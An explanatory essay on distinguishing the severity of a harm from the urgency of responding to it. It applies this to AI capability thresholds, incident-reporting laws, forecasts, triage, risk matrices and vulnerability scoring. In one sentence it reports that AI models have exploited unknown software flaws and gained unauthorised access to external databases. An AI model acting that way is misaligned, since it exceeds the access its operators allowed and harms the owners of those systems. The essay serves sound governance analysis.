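# Severity and Urgency in AI Capability Thresholds and Escalation Rules

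## The two questions, and where AI governance has to answer them

Severity and urgency are separate judgements about a possible harm. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. Urgency is how soon someone has to decide what to do about it. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI), legislators who regulate them and forecasters constantly make both judgements, about dangers ranging from online scams to engineered pandemics. Two invented cases show how much the judgements can differ.

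A swindler is using a chatbot to write messages that appear to come from a bank. About one person an hour falls for them and loses $200. The company that runs the chatbot can close the swindler's account within ten minutes of deciding to.

Engineers at another company expect that in three years their models will be able to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Nobody has been harmed so far, but the safeguards, such as better filters on the model's answers and much tighter security around the model, will take three years to build.

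Almost anyone would say the pathogen is worse, because it could kill a great many people, while the fraud costs its victims some savings. The decision about the pathogen can't wait, even though the danger is three years away, because the building will also take three years. If work starts a month from now, it will finish a month after the models arrive. The fraud shouldn't wait either, because every hour brings another victim, but a day's delay there costs about $5,000, and refunds could make up most of that.

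Now suppose the safeguards take only six months to build. The decision can then wait for up to two and a half years, or somewhat less if the engineers want a margin for error. The shorter building time makes the decision less urgent but doesn't change the severity, because the pathogen is just as deadly.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a decision of this kind in November 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had put off training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main aims were to secure the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy it) and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.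 *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees out of the teams that build its models, after shifting dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in the preceding months. Extra staff should shorten the time that safeguards take, and a later training run lengthens the time available, so Anthropic was working on both sides of the subtraction. Amodei called the cost of the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

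Most such decisions arise from company policies, legal duties to report incidents, and forecasts rather than from an essay by a chief executive.

### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy for managing severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). They include Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which calls its policy the Preparedness Framework.

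Companies revise these policies often. Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, and Anthropic has issued five of its own in 2026 alone. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

Nine of the twelve policies in METR's survey contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability at which the developer is supposed to strengthen its safeguards. An example would be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a biological weapon.

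Developers who base thresholds on ability are making a compromise. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, compares ability with the alternatives. The computing power used in training is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to danger because better algorithms can produce a risky model with less computation. A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum probability of a given number of deaths, would be the most direct choice. Aviation regulators set limits like that using long records of well-understood failures, but AI developers have no comparable record. Ability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computing power is.

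Deciding whether a model needs a safeguard usually starts with trying to find out what the model adds to what people can already do. In one design the Frontier Model Forum describes, novices work through a simulation of the central steps of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare how often each group succeeds. The developer then checks the results against its threshold.

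Because a model can improve between rounds of testing, a developer may also leave a safety buffer, a margin below the threshold that gives early warning. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds" for this purpose. When a model reaches one, the company assesses how close the model is to the real threshold, consults experts and prepares a response plan. The plan usually includes protecting the weights from theft and limiting what users can get the model to do. Someone with authority then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

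If the safeguards fall short, the developer may have to stop. METR found conditions for halting a model's release in nine of the twelve policies, and conditions for halting its development in eight.

OpenAI went through much of this sequence in 2026 with a model called Astra. The company first judged that Astra might reach the highest level of cybersecurity capability in its framework, and then ran further evaluations. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, concluded that the model had reached that level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to receive this designation, which obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards.

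Frameworks also vary in how firmly they bind the companies that write them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what the whole industry should do at each threshold, but the company no longer commits to doing all of it alone. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

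*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers and found many of their commitments too vague for outsiders to predict what the companies would do. A company that combined the best practices of all its peers would still have scored only 54%, about three times the median score. When a threshold is crossed, outsiders often know little more than that some response should follow.

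Timing is part of the reason for having thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum argues for setting them before development begins, because addressing the risks before release may take significant resources and a long lead time. A developer that waits for proof of danger may start its safeguards too late, as in the pathogen case.

Findings about present and approaching danger can also differ for the same model. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the models that Anthropic had in mid-July. METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. Both findings can be right, and anyone who asked METR only "how worried should we be?" would have missed one of them.

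### Incident reporting laws

Frameworks began as voluntary documents, and legislators have since built on them. GovAI traces their influence in California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework.

These statutes can also require developers to report incidents, which means notifying a public authority when an event of a defined kind occurs. The developer has to notice the event, judge whether it meets the legal definition, and send a report before a deadline. California's term is "critical safety incident", and the European term is "serious incident".

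*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the categories under both laws cover only events in which harm has already occurred. The duty to report therefore mostly begins when it is too late to prevent that particular harm. A report can still help the authority limit the damage or prevent the next case.

The reports also have a longer-term use. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study of how California should implement SB 53, describes a dilemma for policymakers. If they respond too early, they may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is an attempt to ease that dilemma by producing evidence while there is still time to use it. The need for that evidence has become more concrete since the law passed. The study notes that AI models have now exploited previously unknown software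 flaws and gained unauthorised access to external databases.

Like the engineers in the pathogen case, the legislators have to ask how long a response would take and whether they have time to learn more before they start one.

### Risk forecasts

An AI risk forecast gives the probability that an event will happen by a certain date. For example, a forecaster might give a 5% chance (an invented figure) that an AI-assisted attack will kill more than a thousand people before the end of 2030. The description of the event conveys how bad it would be, and the date limits when it might happen. The forecast does not include how long preparation would take, so a reader cannot tell from it alone whether preparation must begin this year.

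A reader also needs to know what the forecaster assumed about other people's behaviour. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to thinking of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do. If he is right, a forecast of 5% could mean that the danger is modest, or that it is large and the forecaster expects people to deal with most of it in time, and these two readings call for very different decisions today.

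The frameworks sometimes rely on forecasts. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. On November 10, 2026, the company stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold, basing the finding on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the filing with a document Anthropic had published a day earlier about its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that document, the company did not consider the model itself to have met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the document covers only Mythos 5.2, while the filing covers the progress Anthropic expects from its research as a whole.

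The filing is a partial exception. Frameworks mostly apply before a capability exists or before the public can use it, reporting laws apply after an event, and forecasts concern events years away, so the people who use them have different facts. A developer with fresh test results knows what a model can do but can only estimate what people will do with it. An official with an incident report has an event to examine but little time to affect it. A forecaster usually has to work from trends and judgement, without a model or an event to examine.

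### Escalation triggers and triage

All of them need a way to decide which issues deserve senior people's attention. An escalation trigger is a condition that moves an issue to a higher authority, a faster deadline or a stronger response. A trigger can be a test result above an alert threshold or an event that fits the legal definition of a serious incident.

Gomez and colleagues developed eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order and arrives at one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. The researchers tried the criteria on ten incidents, of which five ended in escalation, two in an alert and three in a discard. The outcome determines the kind of response,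 but how quickly it must start is a separate decision, and two incidents labelled "escalate" may leave very different amounts of time.

That matters most in triage, when there are more cases than people to handle them and someone has to decide which get attention first. Ziosi and colleagues list the triage of incident information among the choices that California has to make as it puts its law into practice. An official might find six reports on the desk in the morning. The most severe may describe damage that can now only be recorded, while a less severe one describes an attack that somebody could still stop before noon. An official who ranks the reports by severity alone will get to the attack too late.

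Developers, legislators and forecasters thus face the same questions. Do their thresholds, legal definitions and probabilities separate the severity of a harm from its timing, or merge the two into one judgement? Where they merge them, how much does this delay safeguards or direct attention to the wrong case? And what can they learn from emergency departments, public warning services and software security teams, which also have to decide with incomplete information what is worst and what cannot wait?

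## What "how bad" and "how soon" mean

A problem can be both urgent and important, as a heart attack is. President Dwight Eisenhower sorted his problems into two separate groups in a 1954 speech, saying, "The urgent are not important, and the important are never urgent." He was quoting someone else, according to *Eisenhower's "Urgent/Important" Principle* (2019), a guide to time management. People do let one quality stand in for the other. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu et al., 2018) reports five experiments in which people became more likely to choose a lower-payoff task over a higher-payoff one when the lower-payoff task merely seemed about to expire. The researchers had controlled for the sensible reasons to do an urgent task first, such as a surer reward or a plan to do the important task afterwards.

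"Important" is too vague a word for judging dangers, because it can mean grave, probable or well documented. "Soon" is also too vague, because it can refer to the date of the harm, how quickly the harm follows its cause, or the deadline for acting.

### How bad

Severity is how bad a harm would be if it happened. It covers the size of the harm (what each affected person suffers or loses), its reach (how many people it affects) and its irreversibility (how much of it cannot be undone).

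The United Nations' *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a guide for businesses, divides severity in nearly the same way, into scale, scope and "irremediable character". An impact needs only one of these to count as severe. A single killing is severe even though it affects only one person. The theft of ten million people's medical records might also be severe, although most of those people would be harmed far less than someone who was killed.

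The guide requires a remedy to restore victims to a situation at least equivalent to the one they were in before. Money counts only so far as it achieves that. A bank that refunds $200 to a fraud victim has undone most of the harm. When a company compensates a family for a death, the payment undoes none of the harm, however large it is. Many harms fall between these two. A person can replace a stolen password in a minute and might rebuild a damaged reputation over some years, but can never make a leaked medical history private again.

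The guide notes that graver and wider harms are often harder to remedy, but one part of severity doesn't reliably predict the others. For example, a faulty update that cuts fifty million people off from an online service for an hour affects a huge number of people, but the recovery is almost complete. The guide also treats severity as relative to the other harms a company has found, so an assessor can use the guide to rank harms but not to calculate how many leaked records equal one death.

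### Likelihood and certainty

Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period. The period is essential, since a 1% chance of an attack this month is a much worse prospect than a 1% chance this century. (How the probability spreads over the years inside the period is a further question, which matters for forecasts.)

Certainty is how good the evidence is that the event is happening or will happen. Suppose two analysts each put the chance of an AI-assisted attack on a city's water supply next year at 10%. One has studied attacks on hundreds of similar utilities, and the other is guessing. They agree on the likelihood, but the guess deserves less trust, and one new piece of evidence could reasonably change it a lot.

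Severity ratings should not take probability into account. If an official lowers a catastrophe from "extreme" to "moderate" because it is improbable, readers can't distinguish it from a moderate harm that is almost sure to happen. Severity and probability combined can be called risk. *Climate tipping points*, by Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, follows insurers in defining risk as probability times damage, and calculating that product requires a separate figure for each.

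It is harder to decide how much weight to give severity and likelihood. Under the United Nations guide, a company may consider probability when deciding which possible harms to address first, but it can't give a severe harm lower priority only because it is unlikely. A company that followed this strictly could stay busy with remote catastrophes while its workers suffer ordinary injuries, but the advice can also be read more loosely, as a warning against ignoring a disaster because it probably won't happen this year. On either reading, the company has to know which of its judgements are about severity and which are about likelihood.

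### Four lengths of time

Another invented case illustrates the terms for "how soon". Intruders have broken into an AI developer's network. They will finish copying the weights of its best model in six days, and a criminal group will then need 120 days to remove the safeguards and use the model to attack hospitals.

Time to harm is the time from now until the harm would occur, which here is 126 days. Onset time is the time between the triggering event, here the theft, and the harm it causes, which is 120 days. A harm can have a short onset time and still be far away. For example, an explosion might be expected within a second of a fault, but the fault itself might not be expected for ten years.

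The intervention window is the time left to prevent or limit the harm. For the developer it is six days, because after that the thieves have their copy and nothing done on the developer's network will get it back. The window closes four months before any patient suffers.

Lead time is the time between deciding on a response and that response taking effect. If the developer's engineers need two days to shut the intruders out, the lead time is two days.

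The hospitals could also protect themselves. If they need 90 days to strengthen their systems, their lead time is far longer than the developer's, but their window is also longer because their defences only have to be ready by day 126, when the attack comes. An intervention window therefore depends on the response as well as the harm, and an assessor's record of a window is incomplete if it leaves out the response.

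### Slack and urgency

Slack is how long a decision can wait:

slack = intervention window − lead time

The developer has four days of slack (six minus two), and the hospitals have 36 (126 minus 90). Urgency is how little slack is left, so the developer's decision is more urgent, although both decisions concern the same attack on the same date.

A more distant harm can also be more urgent than a nearer one. Suppose one harm is due in 10 days and the response takes one day, while another is due in three years and the response takes three years. If each response still works when it finishes just before the harm, the first can wait nine days, but the second has to start now.

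| | Harm in 10 days | Harm in 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention window | 10 days | 3 years |
| Lead time | 1 day | 3 years |
| Slack | 9 days | none |

The later harm is more urgent because someone has to decide about it today, whereas the decision about the nearer harm can wait until next week. If the staff are free, they may as well deal with the nearer harm this afternoon. Slack matters when they are busy and have to leave something until later.

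Lenton and colleagues measure urgency with the same two quantities, but they divide the reaction time by the intervention time left, whereas the formula above subtracts. Their ratio is 0.1 for the ten-day harm and 1 for the three-year harm. When it exceeds 1, in their words, "we have lost control", and slack is negative.

The two measures can still rank cases differently. Suppose one response takes nine days of a ten-day window, and another takes nine and a half years of a ten-year window. The ten-year case is more urgent by division (0.95 against 0.9), but the ten-day case is more urgent by subtraction, because someone must decide within a day instead of within six months. An official choosing which case to handle first needs the subtraction. The ratio is more useful for judging how well a plan would withstand an overrun. If both responses start now and take a tenth longer than planned,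 the short one still finishes in time and the long one finishes more than five months late.

Both the window and the lead time are estimates, so slack is a range. If the safeguards are expected to take three years but could take between two and a half and four, a three-year window leaves slack of between six months and minus one year. A developer who reports slack as zero leaves out the chance that the safeguards are already late.

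### Testing the definitions

The bank fraud described earlier happens fast, but its harm is easy to repair. The next victim is an hour away and the lead time is ten minutes, so the chatbot company has 50 minutes of slack to save that victim. By the definition, this is very urgent but not severe. If the company misses the deadline, one more person loses $200 and a new deadline arrives an hour later. Little slack is therefore not enough to give a case top priority, because the consequences of missing the deadline also matter.

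A slow harm that nobody could repair may be much less urgent. Suppose containers of buried waste will corrode in 300 years and permanently poison a region's groundwater, but engineers could replace them within five years at any time before then. The slack is 295 years. A government might still replace them early because it doesn't trust its successors to remember. In that case it should use a shorter window that ends when it expects people to forget.

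The window can also close long before anyone feels the harm. Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues (2018), in *The point of no return for climate action*, calculated how late governments could start cutting emissions and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming below 2°C in the year 2100. They could wait until 2035 if the share of renewable energy then rose by two percentage points a year, and until 2045 if it rose by five. The faster rise allowed them to start ten years later with the same temperature limit and target year.

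When the researchers allowed only a 5% chance of missing the target instead of 33%, the deadline moved earlier, and governments following the slower path would have had to start by 2022. Slack therefore has no definite value until someone specifies which outcome to avoid and what chance of failure is acceptable.

Aengenheyster and colleagues use "point of no return" for the last moment to begin acting, when slack runs out. Other climate researchers use the term for a later point. In *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008), it is a state of the climate beyond which a consequence is inevitable even if people reduce what is driving the warming. The intervention window closes at that point, so a government that waited until then to decide would be too late by the full lead time.

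*Target atmospheric CO2* also distinguishes the point of no return from the "tipping level", the amount of warming influence that would bring about the consequence if it lasted long enough. Because oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, people could exceed the tipping level for a while and still avoid the consequence if they got back below it before irreversible change began. The tipping level is easier to estimate than the point of no return because records of past climates give evidence about it. Researchers may therefore know which level is dangerous far better than they know when it will be too late to prevent the harm.

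There can still be time to act even after the damage has started. *Time Dependent Saddle Node Bifurcation* (2016), a mathematical study of sudden transitions, describes a yeast population that begins to crash because of repeated dilution. Quickly adding enough yeast cells can still rescue the population at any point before it has died out completely.

Some harms can no longer be prevented. Lenton and colleagues think the ice around the Amundsen Sea in West Antarctica may already have passed its tipping point. Its collapse could cause the rest of the West Antarctic ice sheet to be lost, raising sea level by about three metres over centuries to millennia. For tipping points in general, they argue that the time left to intervene may have shrunk towards zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. On those figures, slack is about minus 30 years.

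As the window shrinks to nothing, the ratio used by Lenton and colleagues grows without limit, and slack falls further below zero. Someone who treated either number as a reason to hurry would put the most effort into the response least likely to work. Negative slack means that the planned response, at its current speed, will come too late to prevent the outcome. If the window is still open, the people in charge can look for something faster. A developer whose safeguards will take four years when dangerous models are three years away could add a cruder filter in six months, or delay the models.

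If the window has closed, people can turn to an outcome they can still affect. Lenton and colleagues estimate that the ice sheets could take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming but less than a thousand above 2°C. Cutting emissions may no longer save the ice, but it would give coastal cities much longer to move. Global Tipping Points' *Key messages* (2023) makes a similar point about tipping points that the world may trigger while emergency action is still under way. People could still reduce the harm by making themselves less vulnerable to it. Slowing the melt and preparing for it each have their own window and lead time, so each has its own urgency.

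### Why irreversibility looks like urgency

Irreversibility is the part of severity that is easiest to mistake for urgency, because it affects how long there is to respond. Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) is about to delete a firm's files by mistake. If the firm keeps backups for 30 days and needs one day to restore them, it can start restoring the files up to 29 days after the deletion and still avoid a permanent loss. Without backups, its last chance to prevent that loss ends when the files are deleted. Any response to an irreversible harm has to take effect before the harm occurs, and the window for acting may close even earlier.

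If a harm is irreversible, planners have to prevent it before it happens, but irreversibility doesn't determine how long that window is. The buried waste would do irreversible damage and leaves 295 years of slack, while the bank fraud is mostly reversible and leaves less than an hour. OpenAI's test for whether a harm is "instantaneous or irremediable" pairs irreversibility with a short onset time, which is different from a short window.

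Delay can also turn a reversible harm into an irreversible one. The United Nations guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers. Their company can reinstate them at first, but if it takes too long, they may have to move away for other work, which makes reinstatement harder. The principle the guide explains gives priority to impacts that are most severe "or where delayed response would make them irremediable". The second half of that rule is about timing. A manager who asked only whether the dismissals were irreversible would correctly answer no on the first day, and might not look at the case again until the workers had gone.

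Judges draw the same distinction. After Ecuadorian security forces entered Mexico's embassy in Quito, the International Court of Justice (2024) considered Mexico's request for an order immediately protecting its buildings, property and archives while the case went on. The court can make such an order only if there is urgency, meaning a "real and imminent risk" of irreparable damage to the rights in dispute before it gives its final decision. That decision is the ordinary remedy, but it takes a long time, so the court needs a faster remedy when the damage could come first.

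Ecuador had formally promised to protect the premises, and the judges held that the promise was legally binding. They unanimously refused the order because there was no urgency at present. They also emphasised the fundamental importance of the rules that protect diplomats, so they did not think the matter trivial. Their idea of urgency is broader than small slack because it also requires a "real" risk, meaning one likely enough to take seriously. Ecuador's promise made another raid less likely but did not change how long a judgment takes.

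### When waiting has a value

Economists have studied how irreversibility should affect the timing of a decision, and their best-known result often favours waiting. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that someone might develop. If people preserve the land, they can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. When they are unsure what the wilderness is worth and expect to learn more, preserving it for now has an extra value, called quasi-option value, because it leaves both choices open.

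Henry (1974) reached a similar result in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't dislike risk.

An invented example shows why. A road would bring benefits of €10 million, and the forest in its way is worth either nothing or €18 million, with equal chances. A planner who uses the forest's average value of €9 million will build at once, for an expected gain of €1 million. Now suppose that a year's study would reveal the forest's true value, but the delay would reduce the road's benefits to €9 million. After the study, the planner would build only if the forest were worthless, gaining €9 million in that case and nothing otherwise. The expected gain from waiting is therefore €4.5 million, compared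 with €1 million from building now. Without the study, waiting a year would reduce the expected gain from €1 million to zero.

The result holds most reliably for all-or-nothing choices such as this one. Economists have debated how far it extends to choices of degree, such as how much forest to clear. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that it holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but that it can fail when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

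In AI governance, irreversibility can be a reason for either caution or delay, depending on which step can't be undone. A developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall the copies, which is a reason to withhold the weights while learning more. Money spent on years of safeguards work can't be recovered either, which is a reason to wait for better evidence that the safeguards are necessary. But if the harm would happen during the wait and couldn't be undone, that is a reason to build the safeguards early.

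While slack remains, a developer who waits today can still decide to act tomorrow. Once the slack is gone, each further day of waiting permanently gives up some of the protection, and in that respect waiting resembles cutting down the forest. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) treats irreversibility and the possibility of delay as two separate characteristics of investment spending, and waiting for information is valuable only when both are present.

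*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the rule that one should invest only when deferring costs more than the information from waiting is expected to be worth. In the pathogen case, a developer who needs only six months to build the safeguards can spend a year studying the threat and lose no protection. If the safeguards take three years, the same year of study means a year in which the models exist without safeguards. It is hard to see what the developer could learn that would justify that exposure when the pathogen could kill a great many people.

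## What a single priority score loses

Organisations often combine their judgements about a danger into one rating, such as "critical" or 8.7 out of 10, and address the highest-rated dangers first. A single rating is quick to read and saves people from arguing over every case. The argument for keeping severity and urgency separate has three premises, each of which faces a serious objection: they can vary independently, they determine different decisions, and nobody can recover both from one ranked score.

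### Severity and urgency can vary independently

The bank fraud is urgent without being severe, and the buried waste is the reverse. A critic could reply that such cases are unusual. Severe harms tend to need large responses, which take longer to build and so leave less slack. People also tolerate less risk of failure when more is at stake, which brings the deadline forward, as in the climate calculations. If severity is usually a fair guide to urgency, a separate urgency field would add little.

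Severity and urgency may well be correlated for these reasons, but the premise requires only that an assessor who knows one can't reliably work out the other. An assessor who guesses urgency from severity will do well on typical cases but misjudge exceptions, such as a modest harm that requires action tonight or a catastrophe that leaves years to gather evidence. Urgency can also change while severity stays the same, as it did when the pathogen safeguards became quicker to build.

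### They settle different decisions

Severity and likelihood together determine how much a response is worth and how senior the person deciding should be, while urgency determines how soon that person must decide. A company shouldn't spend $10 million to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million, and it shouldn't leave a junior engineer to decide whether a risk of mass death is acceptable.

In practice these roles overlap. A board that needs two days to meet can't make a decision that is due in 20 minutes, so urgency affects who decides. It also affects spending, because overtime and emergency contractors are expensive. Severity can affect the schedule, since managers may sensibly start early on the most severe problems in case their estimates are wrong.

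The overlap makes it more important to record both judgements. Suppose two threats are equally severe, but one leaves 20 minutes of slack and the other six months. The first requires the company to have already authorised the engineer on duty to shut the model down and tell the chief executive afterwards. The second gives the board time to commission a study before it decides. If the company labels both threats only "critical", the engineer may wait for the board's approval on the first, or the board may rush its decision on the second.

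### One ranked score cannot give both back

Suppose an organisation rates severity and urgency from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. A case with severity 5 and urgency 1 scores 5, and so does a case with severity 1 and urgency 5. The buried waste and the bank fraud would get the same priority, and a reader who saw only the scores couldn't tell them apart.

Adding or weighting the ratings causes similar collisions. A designer could avoid them by giving each of the 25 combinations its own number, such as 51 for severity 5 and urgency 1, but that number is still two ratings written side by side. Staff who sort by it rank everything by severity and use urgency only to break ties.

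A well-designed formula can give a team an order of work, but a manager still needs the original ratings to judge how long the next case on the list can wait and whether to hire more people so that work on both can start now. The order also goes out of date, because slack shrinks every day. A case that belongs in tenth place on Monday may belong in first place on Thursday, even with no new information about it.

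### The objection from expected loss

Decision theory offers a deeper objection to rating severity and urgency separately. An analyst could calculate the expected loss (likelihood times loss) for each date on which a response might start. The matter is urgent if the expected loss rises steeply with delay, and the response can wait if it barely changes. The analyst can then choose the schedule with the lowest total expected loss, and no longer needs the separate ratings.

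This is right in theory, but an expected loss for every possible start date is a curve, not a single score. The curve's height reflects how bad and how likely the harm is, and its slope reflects how much waiting would add to the expected loss. The full curve preserves both judgements in more detail than two ratings could, but an analyst who reports only today's value loses that information. Developers also rarely have the evidence to draw such a curve for a danger from a new AI model. They can produce a rough severity rating and a rough estimate of slack instead.

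Where someone can estimate the curve, it gives a direct way to compare delays:

cost of delay = likelihood × loss × fall in the chance of prevention

Likelihood here means the chance of the harm if nobody responds. The last term is how much the delay reduces the chance that the response will work. The formula leaves out any other effects of waiting, so if each hour of delay also brings new victims, the analyst has to add their losses.

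### Two threats and one team

Suppose a small team faces two threats. Threat A has a 90% chance of causing a $100,000 loss in 10 days, and the team can reliably stop it with one day's work.

Threat B would cause a loss of 10,000, has a likelihood of 10% and is more than a year away. The work against it will take months, and each week of delay in starting lowers the chance of prevention by one percentage point. Once the work is under way, a day's break does no damage.

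Delaying A by a week adds no expected loss, because the team can still stop it. Delaying B by a week adds an expected loss of 0.10 × 10,000 × 0.01 = 10. The team should therefore start on B this week, but it must turn to A by day 9.

| Delay from today | Cost of delaying A | Cost of delaying B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 0 | 10 |
| 9 days | 0 | about 13 |
| 2 weeks | 90 | 20 |

Suppose the team ranks the threats by expected loss alone. B scores 1,000 and A scores 90, so the team correctly starts with B. But B stays at the top for months because the work against it is unfinished. A team that always works on the top item will miss A's deadline and incur an expected loss of 90, which it could have avoided by spending a day on A instead of B.

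Ranking by date alone puts A first, so B starts a day late, which adds about 1.4 to the expected loss. That is a small increase, but B's date is distant, and every new case with a nearer date will also go ahead of it. If cases like A keep arriving for ten weeks, the delay to B will add 100, more than the expected loss from A.

Scoring priority by the harm from delay also loses information, because the ranking can change with the length of the delay. Delaying B does more harm over one week, but delaying A does more over two. The team needs to know A's deadline as well as the harm from waiting until next week.

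The formula also separates the size of a danger from what a team can do about it. If the chance of preventing B were close to zero and stayed there, delay would do almost no additional harm, even though the expected loss would still be 1,000.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler tool, the risk matrix, which is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating or a colour, such as green, yellow or red. The matrix has no separate axis for time, and even combining just likelihood and severity into one rating can rank hazards in the wrong order.

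In a mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Very different risks often fall into the same cell, and the smaller of two risks can get the higher rating. Cox also showed that where frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, following the ratings can be worse than choosing at random.

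A four-cell matrix shows how this happens. Suppose it counts a likelihood above 50% as high and a loss above 50 as high. A hazard with a likelihood of 40% and a loss of 35 gets the rating "low" because it is low on both axes, although its expected loss is 14. A hazard with a likelihood of 60% and a loss of 15 and one with a likelihood of 15% and a loss of 60 both get "medium" because each is high on one axis, but each has an expected loss of only 9. A manager who deals with the "medium" hazards first would leave the hazard with the largest expected loss until last.

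*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox in which a matrix in a US military standard reverses the order of two fuel-leak hazards.

Better design can prevent some of these errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the conditions under which a matrix agrees with a numerical ranking. One basic condition is that every hazard in a red cell should have a higher expected loss than every hazard in a green cell. No cell in the row for the lowest likelihoods can therefore be red, because that row includes hazards whose likelihood, and therefore expected loss, is almost zero.

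This creates a problem for anyone worried about improbable catastrophes. If the designer follows the rule, even the worst event imaginable can't get the top rating in the lowest likelihood row. If the designer colours that cell red anyway so that senior people notice it, the ratings no longer match expected loss. An organisation that reports severity separately can alert its board to a possible catastrophe without implying that it is likely.

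Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings, but argues that risk matrices are still worth keeping because they prompt useful discussion and keep a workshop on track. He thinks the discussion is sometimes worth more than the rating. That benefit comes from placing each hazard on two axes, so a team can have it without reducing the result to a colour.

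### Severity scores and the flaws that attackers use

Software security provides better evidence about priority scores because researchers can compare the scores with what attackers later did. Security teams learn of far more flaws than they can fix promptly, so many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). It gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker could use it and what damage could follow. Scores of 7 and above count as high or critical.

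In the conference presentation *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System*, Roytman and Jacobs (2019) measured how well CVSS severity scores picked out the flaws that attackers exploited. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a team would have fixed by following a rule, and efficiency is the share of the team's fixes that went to exploited flaws. A team that fixed everything with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have had coverage of about 45–65% and efficiency of about 5–7%. Attackers had exploited 5.5% of all the flaws in the data, so a team choosing at random would have had an efficiency of about 5.5%, and the severity score was little better than chance at picking out exploited flaws.

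The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which began in 2019, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. The security company Tenable reports results from a July 2024 study by the Cyentia Institute and FIRST, an association of security response teams. In that study, fixing flaws with an EPSS probability of 0.6 or more gave about 60% coverage (the share of exploited flaws that were fixed) and 80% efficiency (the share of fixed flaws that were exploited). Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 raised coverage to 80% but reduced efficiency to 50%.

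To make these percentages easier to compare, the table converts them to numbers of repairs, assuming attackers will exploit 1,000 flaws. The CVSS row uses the midpoint of each range that Roytman and Jacobs found.

| Rule | Exploited flaws the team fixes | Total flaws the team fixes |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or more (2019 data) | 550 | about 9,200 |
| EPSS 0.6 or more (2024 data) | 600 | 750 |
| EPSS 0.1 or more (2024 data) | 800 | 1,600 |

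The comparison is rough because the CVSS and EPSS figures come from different years and different records of exploitation, but the difference in workload is very large. In the table, moving the EPSS cutoff from 0.6 to 0.1 catches 200 more exploited flaws but requires 850 more repairs.

The poor results come from using a severity score to estimate likelihood, so they don't show that CVSS fails at its job. Empirical Security's *EPSS* notes that the CVSS documentation clearly describes the scores as measures of technical severity, not risk or exploitation, although many practitioners expect them to track exploitation.

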